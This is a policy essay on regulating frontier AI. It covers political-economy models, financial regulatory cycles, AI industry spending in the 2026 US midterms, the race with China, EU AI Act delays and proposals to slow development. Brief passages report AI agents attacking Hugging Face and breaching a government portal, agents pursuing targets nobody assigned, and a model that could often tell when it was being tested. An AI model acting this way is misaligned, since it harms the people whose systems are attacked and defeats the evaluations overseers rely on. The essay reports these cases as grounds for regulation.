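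A fall in share prices is a poor guide to C, the cost of tightening. It reflects lower expected profits, but competitors or customers would gain some of what the company loses. The price may recover if the rule turns out to be mild. But the minister sees the fall the same afternoon, and nobody publishes a daily figure for the harm a rule prevents.

### Callander's race

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes the political side of this problem as a race. It starts from Gans's assumption that people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, so the regulator's knowledge grows with the industry.

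Callander also argues that growth brings political power. Politicians want votes, so a voter has little influence on an issue that won't change how she votes. Groups that can deliver votes, whether through members, donations or a popular message, have much more. Callander takes this from the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that the influence of the interest groups on each side predicts a political outcome better than opinion polls do. An industry's influence depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, how much public sympathy and money it has, and where its voters live.

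His last premise is that the industry will use its power to stop rules that would hurt it. If so, the regulator gradually loses the ability to act, and by the time she knows which rule would work, it may be too late to impose it.

A hypothetical example shows why a boom makes this worse. Suppose a regulator needs 15 units of experience to know which rule would work, where one unit is the amount of AI use in the industry's first year. Once yearly use passes 10 units, the industry can block any rule. If use doubles every year, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8. The regulator has her 15 units at the end of the fourth year, when yearly use is 8, so she can still act. If use triples every year, it runs 1, 3, 9, 27. She has only 13 units after three years, and in the fourth year the industry can block any rule she proposes. With faster growth, she gets the experience she needs a little sooner, but the industry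 becomes strong enough to block her much sooner.

The race also matters for Gans's advice, which depends on whether a regulator can reverse course. Callander's regulator may allow wide use because she believes she can stop it later, then discover that the industry won't let her.

Callander also expects politics to distort the technology. The first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Newcomers then have a reason to copy that approach, since the standards may exclude a company with a very different design. A safer way of building AI could therefore lose out even if it worked well.

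Two of the premises are open to doubt. Regulators can learn some things from laboratory tests, without waiting for the industry to grow. And an industry that does visible harm as it grows may lose public sympathy faster than it gains money, which would strengthen the regulator's position. Callander allows for this by listing money as only one part of political weight.

### Two remedies

Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, which would make it harder for the industry's political allies to influence decisions about tightening rules. Congress could still overrule the agency, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate because the filibuster lets a minority block them. An industry with support from only a simple majority of senators would not have enough votes to change the agency's powers.

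The obvious danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Callander thinks a new agency devoted to AI would reduce this danger. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. A smaller step would be to assign AI to one existing agency in advance, so that companies can't seek out the most lenient one. Legislators would then also be choosing whether lawyers, economists or engineers regulate AI, which Callander thinks matters.

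An agency that deals only with AI would depend on a handful of companies for most of its information and many of its recruits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is also a doubtful model. Congress created it in 2010, after a crisis had discredited the banks, and a government that wants to act before a crisis would not have that opportunity. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work, without needing a Senate vote. An AI agency would also be hard to create, because the bill would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

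Callander's other remedy is to let AI companies grow rich but stop them from combining the things that make an industry politically strong. For example, the government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message. How the industry divides will depend partly on whether rules apply to the underlying models or to the products other companies build on them. In the best case, rival AI companies would lobby against each other, and policymakers would learn from the argument.

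Breaking up an industry takes a lot of political power, so this remedy also has to come early. The hope that policymakers will learn from rival lobbyists is in tension with Callander's earlier work with Li, in which more competition made companies' advice less informative. Both can be true if the rivals want different rules, because each then has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. American AI companies did split politically in 2026, but the result was not very informative.

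### What happened to the rules in financial booms

Finance has had enough booms for researchers to check whether rules weaken during them. The law professor Erik Gerding studied more than three centuries of them. Gerding, in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation*, describes five ways in which rules fail just as markets overheat:

- Governments repeal rules, grant exemptions, enforce less and subsidise favoured investments.
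- Companies break rules more readily, because the profit is immediate and the penalty seems distant.
- Companies put more effort into finding ways around the rules.
- Some rules amplify booms and busts without anyone changing them.
- Other rules, such as government guarantees, encourage investors to crowd into the same assets.

The first three could easily happen with AI. A developer in a close race has more to gain from skipping a test, and a company could design a model to fall just under a legal threshold. The other two have more to do with banks and credit. Gerding concludes that the central problem is getting officials to use their existing powers at the right moment. That applies directly to the European AI Office, whose formal powers are strong.

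*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares ten booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the crises that began in 2008. In nearly all of them, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits the pattern least well, and Dagher suggests that strong, uncorrupt institutions may have helped. The party in power lost office after almost every crash, usually to opponents who promised to be tougher on finance.

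The earliest case shows that both tightening and loosening can be badly timed. After the South Sea crash, the Bubble Act barred people in England from forming joint-stock companies without Parliament's approval, which held back the country's financial development for about a century. Parliament repealed it under intense lobbying in 1825, at the height of the next bubble, and a crisis followed.

Budgets and staff numbers give some support to the idea that tightening gets harder as an industry grows. Spending by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, rose steadily from 1985 to 1995, stayed level through the internet boom of the late 1990s, and grew rapidly after the crash. Staff numbers at Japan's Ministry of Finance fell during the boom of the 1980s. In Ireland, though, the central bank kept increasing its spending on staff throughout the boom, even as the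 government advertised its light-touch regulation. Dagher warns that budgets are a crude measure, because a well-staffed regulator can still choose not to act.

A later paper, *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), offers an explanation. In its model, politicians seeking re-election can make regulation follow the market more closely than is good for society. When some politicians are incompetent and voters are polarised, competent ones take risks with regulation as a signal to voters.

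Dagher studied only ten booms and chose them mostly from a well-known list of history's greatest bubbles, so every one ended in a crash. Governments may also have loosened rules in booms that ended quietly. The study can show that rules tend to weaken in booms that end in a crash, but not how often weaker rules lead to one. Dagher takes no position on whether any period's rules were too strict or too lax.

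The comparison between financial regulation and AI works better for politics than for economics. Looser lending rules put more credit into the market, which pushes prices up and makes the loans look safe. Looser AI rules have no such direct effect on share prices, although the data-centre boom relies on a lot of borrowed money. Financial regulators started with rules that could erode, whereas most governments have few binding AI rules, so the greater risk with AI is that a boom prevents governments from making rules at all.

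Financial rules tend to tighten after a crash, but AI rules may not. Banks' losses are visible, and Dagher finds that the countries whose governments lost the most money in the latest crises tightened their rules most. A crash in AI shares would cost investors a lot without showing whether any model was dangerous, and a government might respond by loosening rules to help the industry recover. If the first clear harm from AI were very large, the regulations that followed would come too late for the people it hurt.

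### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors copied a political strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake, a group of crypto-funded super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums), spent more than $133 million, a record for an industry-funded group, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*. Its advertisements attacked politicians the industry disliked and praised those it liked, on whatever subject would move voters, and did not mention crypto.

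Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, did the same for AI. It wants one national approach to AI regulation. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. The companies say they are independent of these groups, according to the Los Angeles Times. The spending figures below come from CNBC's analysis of filings up to 20 October, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

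| | Lighter, uniform rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Best-known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
| Spent in primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent in general elections | About $8 million | $6.9 million |

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator and the main author of the state's RAISE Act. A committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, 35 percent to 39, even though the committee supporting him spent more. Politicians elsewhere could see that writing an AI safety law had led to millions of dollars in spending against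 a candidate.

Money had more effect where only one side spent it. In a Republican primary in Montana, a super PAC with OpenAI's co-founder among its backers spent $877,000 on advertisements for one candidate, who won by 30 points. But Fortune (2026) concluded in June that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that both networks then mostly withdrew from the general election. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) relays The Intercept's explanation that the industry retreated because it had seen how the public felt about data centres and AI.

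The general election went badly for the industry's allies. A new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres, almost all of them hostile, according to International Business Times. That is more than twice what both AI networks spent on federal candidates. Some candidates the networks had backed in primaries won in November, though many of them might have won anyway.

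In Callander's terms, the AI industry had plenty of money but not much public sympathy, so its market value gave it less political power than he might have expected. The money still matters. By early July the two largest groups had raised more than $200 million, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill has to consider what such a group could still spend against her, and if she dropped the bill, the effect would not show up in any election result.

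Policymakers learned little about AI from the contest. The Los Angeles Times describes advertisements about economic opportunity and immigration, and Anthropic's side ran equally generic ones. Callander hopes that rival companies will inform policymakers, but that may be more likely in private lobbying than in election campaigns, where neither side gains by explaining a model's risks.

### Washington against the states

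With no federal law on frontier models, the industry's opponents have had the most success in state capitals. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision almost unanimously in July, shortly before Leicht wrote his essay. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

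An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. A White House framework of March 2026 called for the federal government to override state AI laws, and a non-profit arm of Leading the Future urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. New York and Illinois went ahead with their own laws anyway.

Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable case, because fifty sets of deadlines and definitions would be expensive to follow and the three existing laws already differ. But replacing state laws before a federal one exists would leave a gap and move every future decision to Congress, where the industry has to win only once. Anthropic supports strong state laws, while OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, according to the Los Angeles Times.

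The midterms made a federal override of state AI laws less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that the federal push against state laws will stall, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed.

### What voters asked for

Polls give the minister reason to act. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that the concern crossed party lines but was stronger among Democrats. In the CNBC survey that UA.News describes, 52 percent of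 registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32 percent did not. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

Olson would ask how many of these people would change their vote over AI, and the evidence conflicts. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two probably measured different things, since a voter can rate several issues as major and still choose because of the cost of living. Politicians who think only the deciding issue matters will pay attention to Buchanan's figure, and on that view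 the industry faces much less pressure than the polls on AI's pace suggest.

Local votes were less ambiguous, with opponents of data centres winning 40 of 41 ballot contests on 3 November. According to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. People who worry about their electricity bills may not care how a company tests its models for hacking, but their votes could unintentionally do part of a regulator's job by slowing the growth in computing power that frontier developers rely on.

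Control of Congress matters more for the rules themselves. The Democrats won both houses on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer, Hashim (2026) accepts that AI did not decide the election but thinks strong legislation is now much more likely. He suspects that a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models will pass early in 2027. His reasons include the size of the Democratic majorities, the poor results of the industry's super PACs, and the chance that Trump will change course after such a defeat.

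On the early count that Hashim used, the Democrats could have had as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes on AI, and many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, according to National Law Review.

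The election doesn't fit Dagher's pattern, in which voters remove the governing party after the crash. The Nasdaq reached a record less than a month before the vote and fell sharply two days after it. Since AI was the deciding issue for so few people, the result is weak evidence that voters will restrain a booming industry. It does show that a boom need not protect the politicians who encourage it.

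### Companies that hold back or ask for rules

Callander assumes that an industry will resist restrictions, but some companies have restricted themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its plans to sell shares that year (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Giving up a finished product despite strong competition is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement.

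OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is weaker evidence that regulators can leave such decisions to companies. OpenAI judged the model by its own standards and could have released it, since no American agency had the power to prevent the release. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A smaller developer that needed the revenue might have decided differently.

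Other companies ask governments for binding rules. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to Public First, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, is sceptical of such support. It points out that AI companies insisted in 2023 that they were worried about safety and favoured regulation, then changed their message as political power in Washington shifted. By this account, the companies' views follow the government's, and their promises to support strict rules are unreliable once those rules come close to passing. Hashim now expects the opposite shift, in which companies tone down their opposition because they don't want to upset a Democratic Congress.

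Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford, which Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission warned about as "moat digging." Suppose an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $5 million a year. That would be a minor expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue, at 1 percent, but it would take 25 percent of revenue from a developer with $20 million and could put it out of business.

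The charge fits some proposals better than others. New York's law exempts companies with lower revenues from its large-developer duties, so the law, which Anthropic supports, gives start-ups an advantage over Anthropic. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would do much more to keep newcomers out. Some supporters of lighter rules also have a financial stake in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, and Brockman is president of one of the largest AI companies.

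A company that wants protection from its rivals may also be right about the danger, so an official can learn more from what its proposal would do than from its motives. If the proposed rule would have delayed the company's own last release, the company is probably not trying to shut out competitors. A proposed exemption from competition law deserves more suspicion, because companies allowed to meet to agree on a slower pace could also agree on prices.

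## The argument that stricter rules mean falling behind

A minister who considers holding back a dangerous model will hear that a rival would simply release one like it. The rival may be another company, but in Washington it is usually China. The argument has three premises:

1. Tightening slows the country or company that does it.
2. Its rivals do not slow down as well.
3. The lost lead costs more than the risk that tightening averts.

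Many American politicians accept all three. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which rejects the idea of a race. The Republican congressman Brett Guthrie, in *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, warns that Chinese technology is nearly level with American technology and that heavy rules would give China an opening.

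The threshold C/(rH) can account for this argument, because C includes the loss of a lead. In the official's example, tightening costs 10 before counting any lost lead and averts an expected harm of 34, so it stays worthwhile unless the expected loss from falling behind exceeds 24. If the lead is worth 100, the argument succeeds only if holding back this one model has more than a 24 percent chance of losing it. Whether that is plausible depends on how large the lead is and what rivals would do.

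### How much of a lead there is to lose

Estimates of the American lead vary with what people measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) starts from a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. It adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka looks only at models that anyone can download and calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

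Much of China's speed comes from following American laboratories closely. Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. They also buy training data months after American laboratories do, at a fraction of the price, and copy techniques that others have already tried. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months.

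If American companies test new models for an extra six months before release, Chinese laboratories also wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap may barely change. A limit on computing power would shrink the lead more, but perhaps less than people expect. If 16 times the computing power adds 13 months to the lead, each doubling adds a little over three. American laboratories that gave up half of their computing power would then lose about three months of their lead.

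ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without losing its lead. The estimate for distillation is the weak point, since it rests on little evidence and American companies are now trying to stop the practice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but delaying a release would hold back Chinese developers less. Coding may be an exception, because customers can see each action a model takes even when its reasoning is hidden.

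The official's model is due out within weeks, and a delay of a month or two would use only part of a seven-month lead. A short lead also limits what the delay can achieve, because hospitals would have perhaps three to seven months to repair their systems before a downloadable model matched it.

### Whether rivals would slow down

The United States can slow Chinese developers whether or not Beijing agrees. Chinese laboratories that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. This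 is one company's forecast, and it is too soon after the rule took effect to know whether it is right.

China restricts its own developers too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers putting restricted models on servers overseas, but not foreigners' access through a website or programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

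These controls limit who gets the technology but not how fast Chinese laboratories build it, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would slow development. They are, however, evidence against the claim that China will accept no restrictions at all. China also did not drop its security assessments for public AI services to catch up with the United States.

The Chinese government has shown no interest in slowing down on American terms. After Amodei's essay in September, its foreign ministry called for cooperation and rejected attempts to curb China's technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that even if Beijing signed an agreement, nobody could verify its compliance, so a deal would slow only the United States. It compares such a deal to the Paris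 climate agreement, under which the United States promised immediate cuts and China promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. China has since installed more wind and solar power than any other country, which weakens the comparison.

Compliance would be hard to check, though. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because outsiders could not detect underground tests from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful model likewise looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An international agreement like the one Britain has called for would probably have to start with things inspectors can count, such as chips.

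### Two countries deciding whether to race

A small example shows when the argument is right. Two countries each choose whether to tighten their rules or race. If both tighten, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage and both take more risk. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table gives the payoffs for one of the countries.

| What the country does | The other tightens | The other races |
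|---|---|---|
| Tightens | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 1 |
| Races and suffers accidents at home that cost 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without the accidents, each country gets 1 more by racing than by tightening its rules, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tightened. A country that tightened alone would get 0.

Accidents at home reverse this. Against a careful rival, a country now gets 2 from racing and 3 from tightening. Against a racing rival, it gets −1 from racing and 0 from tightening. It should therefore tighten even if it is certain that its rival won't. Tightening becomes the better choice once accidents reduce the racer's payoff by more than 1.

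This holds only if accidents harm the country that races. If each racer's accidents instead lower the other country's payoff by 2, racing still gives a country 4 rather than 3 when its rival is careful, and −1 rather than −2 when its rival races. Both countries then race and end up worse off than if there had been no accidents. The 2026 incidents did harm both at home and abroad. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, and its agents breached an Australian government portal.

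A short lead can also make each country prefer to do whatever the other does, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. This happens, for example, if there are no accidents and a rival catches up so quickly that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4.

The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model of this kind from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Its outcome depends on the gap in ability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. According to the article, the country behind stops doing this when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, telling Beijing what happened at Hugging Face might do more to slow it down than another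 export rule.

Governments act on the payoffs they believe in. In September, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If winning matters that much, few accidents could outweigh it. The small damage from the 2026 incidents gives his view some support. The case for a government tightening its rules alone depends on accidents that have not happened yet. If the chance of an accident is 17 percent, as the official estimated, an accident would have to cause a loss of about 6 in the table's units for the expected loss to exceed 1.

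Several observations would help show which version is closest to the truth. Incident reports could record where the victims were and what the damage cost, so that officials don't have to guess. Epoch AI's dates already show how long followers take to match a new model. If that gap stayed at seven months through an American delay, it would suggest that Chinese progress depends on American releases. If it shrank by a month for each month of delay, the people who put the lead first would have been right that rivals keep advancing during a delay.

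### Mutually assured deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the fullest attack on the argument, accepts the aim of national security but concludes that dropping safety rules does not achieve it. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a country's lead will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that speed makes the country safer on balance.

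Abiri questions whether a lead would last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months. If leads are that brief, giving up lasting safety for an advantage of a few months makes little sense. Supporters of the argument can reply that a lead in time can persist while test scores converge, and the later estimates of about seven months suggest that it has. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's abilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity, so a country seven months ahead would be twice as far along in the first and about 2.6 times as far along in the second. If AI increasingly builds its own successors, the leader may pull further ahead.

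Abiri also argues that good rules don't slow companies much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, companies report that well-designed governance makes development smoother, and environmental standards helped create the electric car industry. A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Abiri's argument seems right for reporting duties and audits. It is less convincing for a rule that holds back a finished model, because AI companies compete over months, while carmakers had years to adapt and electric cars received large subsidies.

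Abiri's last and strongest point is that a country that strips away safeguards gets more hacking and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Because the technology spreads so fast, America's adversaries can also get unsafe American models. In the example above, this would mean that racing does more than 1 unit of harm to the racer.

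The strongest argument against stricter rules is compatible with taking the danger seriously. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, want the United States to extend its lead over China because a lead gives it time. A government whose companies are a year ahead, rather than a month, can stop and fix a problem without falling behind, and has something to offer in negotiations. They recommend preparing for a slowdown but doubt that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. Two of their tests for any measure are that it should target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, and that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries.

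That position and Abiri's imply similar advice for the official. If a lead is valuable because it allows caution, some warning sign must justify giving up part of it. People who put the lead first rarely say which sign that would be, and their opponents rarely say how small the lead would have to be before they agreed to stop giving it up.

Some supporters of the argument also gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The article quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Still, the race could be real even if American companies profit from it.

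### Europe postpones its rules

European governments accepted a version of the argument in 2026. They feared falling further behind, since no European developer was leading. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, as part of a package meant to make European companies more competitive by cutting the cost of complying with digital laws. The Commission also proposed the delay because the standards bodies were late with the technical documents that would tell companies how to comply.

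The Commission wanted the rules to start once those documents were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to use only the fixed dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and schooling | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
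| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

Even after the amendment, Mondaq calls the Act the world's most comprehensive law on AI. The delay didn't change the AI Office's powers over frontier developers, although the race between countries is mainly about frontier models. The postponed rules cover uses whose harms fall mostly on Europeans, such as a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects applicants, and they apply equally to foreign companies selling in Europe. It was still fair to worry that a European bank subject to these rules might adopt AI more slowly than an American one, and it was sensible to wait for the standards. But the Act can't explain much of Europe's lag in building frontier models, because Europe trailed before any of the Act's duties applied.

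### The same race between companies

Companies make this argument about their competitors. Rodriguez recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company did pause its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security around its Astra model. Testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it.

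In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Their statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The employees did not ask for a slowdown at that point.

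On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on targets nobody had given them, so a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he now argued that an extra year or two would be well worth having.

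He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The heads of rival companies backed Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development to different degrees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The promise about evaluators was the only commitment, and companies have only partly kept it. The blogger thezvi reports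 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are letting evaluators in but withholding some access to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei also wanted to slow down and widen the American lead at the same time, by limiting China's access to chips. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the state-run China Daily as calling the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The two aims are compatible if ChinaTalk's estimates are right, but a country has less reason to trust the people proposing an agreement if it is losing access to chips while being asked to join.

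### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law makes the second step difficult. Companies usually break US antitrust law if they agree to produce less than they would under competition. According to Lawfare, a court that viewed a joint pause as such an agreement would treat it as illegal in itself. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting.

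Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

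Public statements of support on a single day are weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs' general point is more interesting because it matches the third row of the table. If courts made developers pay for the harm they caused, each company would bear the cost of racing and would slow down without a pact. But liability does little to prevent disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. Without liability, companies deciding alone would all race, as in the top two rows.

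Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who suspected the companies of "moat digging", said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts thought a waiver was unnecessary because the authorities had already said that companies may share cybersecurity information. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without a waiver.

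The two sides may have meant different things. Companies can probably tell each other about a dangerous behaviour without breaking the law, but a promise to train the next model more slowly is much closer to limiting output. Lawfare discusses a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the scheme commits them to pause. Huijts thinks European law may similarly allow talks on common safety standards if they do not stop other companies from entering or expanding in the market.

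By October the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That request supports Ferguson's suspicion more than the narrow waiver did. If a law bound every developer, the companies would not need an exemption, because they would have nothing to agree on.

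Amodei moved in that direction on 30 November, when he asked Congress for five rules. One would require testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders, and another would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, and has postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The delay is at least six weeks, and the company says it will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. None of its main rivals has announced a matching delay, so the next few months may show how much a leading company loses by slowing down alone.

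## Rules and triggers agreed in advance

Anthropic chose to delay its next model in the middle of a race, when that choice is hardest. The official with the alarming test result is in much the same position. Suppose that a year earlier the government had passed a rule delaying the sale of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The delay would last 60 days, to give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems. The official would then only have to find out whether the model meets the condition. A trigger is a condition like this, fixed in advance together with the response it sets off.

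Settling the response early changes the politics. When legislators write the rule, nobody knows whose model will meet the condition first, so a company may accept a delay that is as likely to fall on a rival. Without a rule, the minister has to step in to stop a release and takes the blame when share prices fall. A rule that blocks the release automatically means the minister would have to step in to allow it, and would take the blame for any attack that followed. Callander describes a race between a regulator's knowledge and an industry's power. A trigger lets legislators act while the industry is still weak, even though the rule has no effect until the evidence arrives. If the trigger is in an American statute, the industry will usually need 60 senators to remove it, whereas 41 could have blocked its passage. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit needs no advance commitment, but only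 because their regulator's aims never change.

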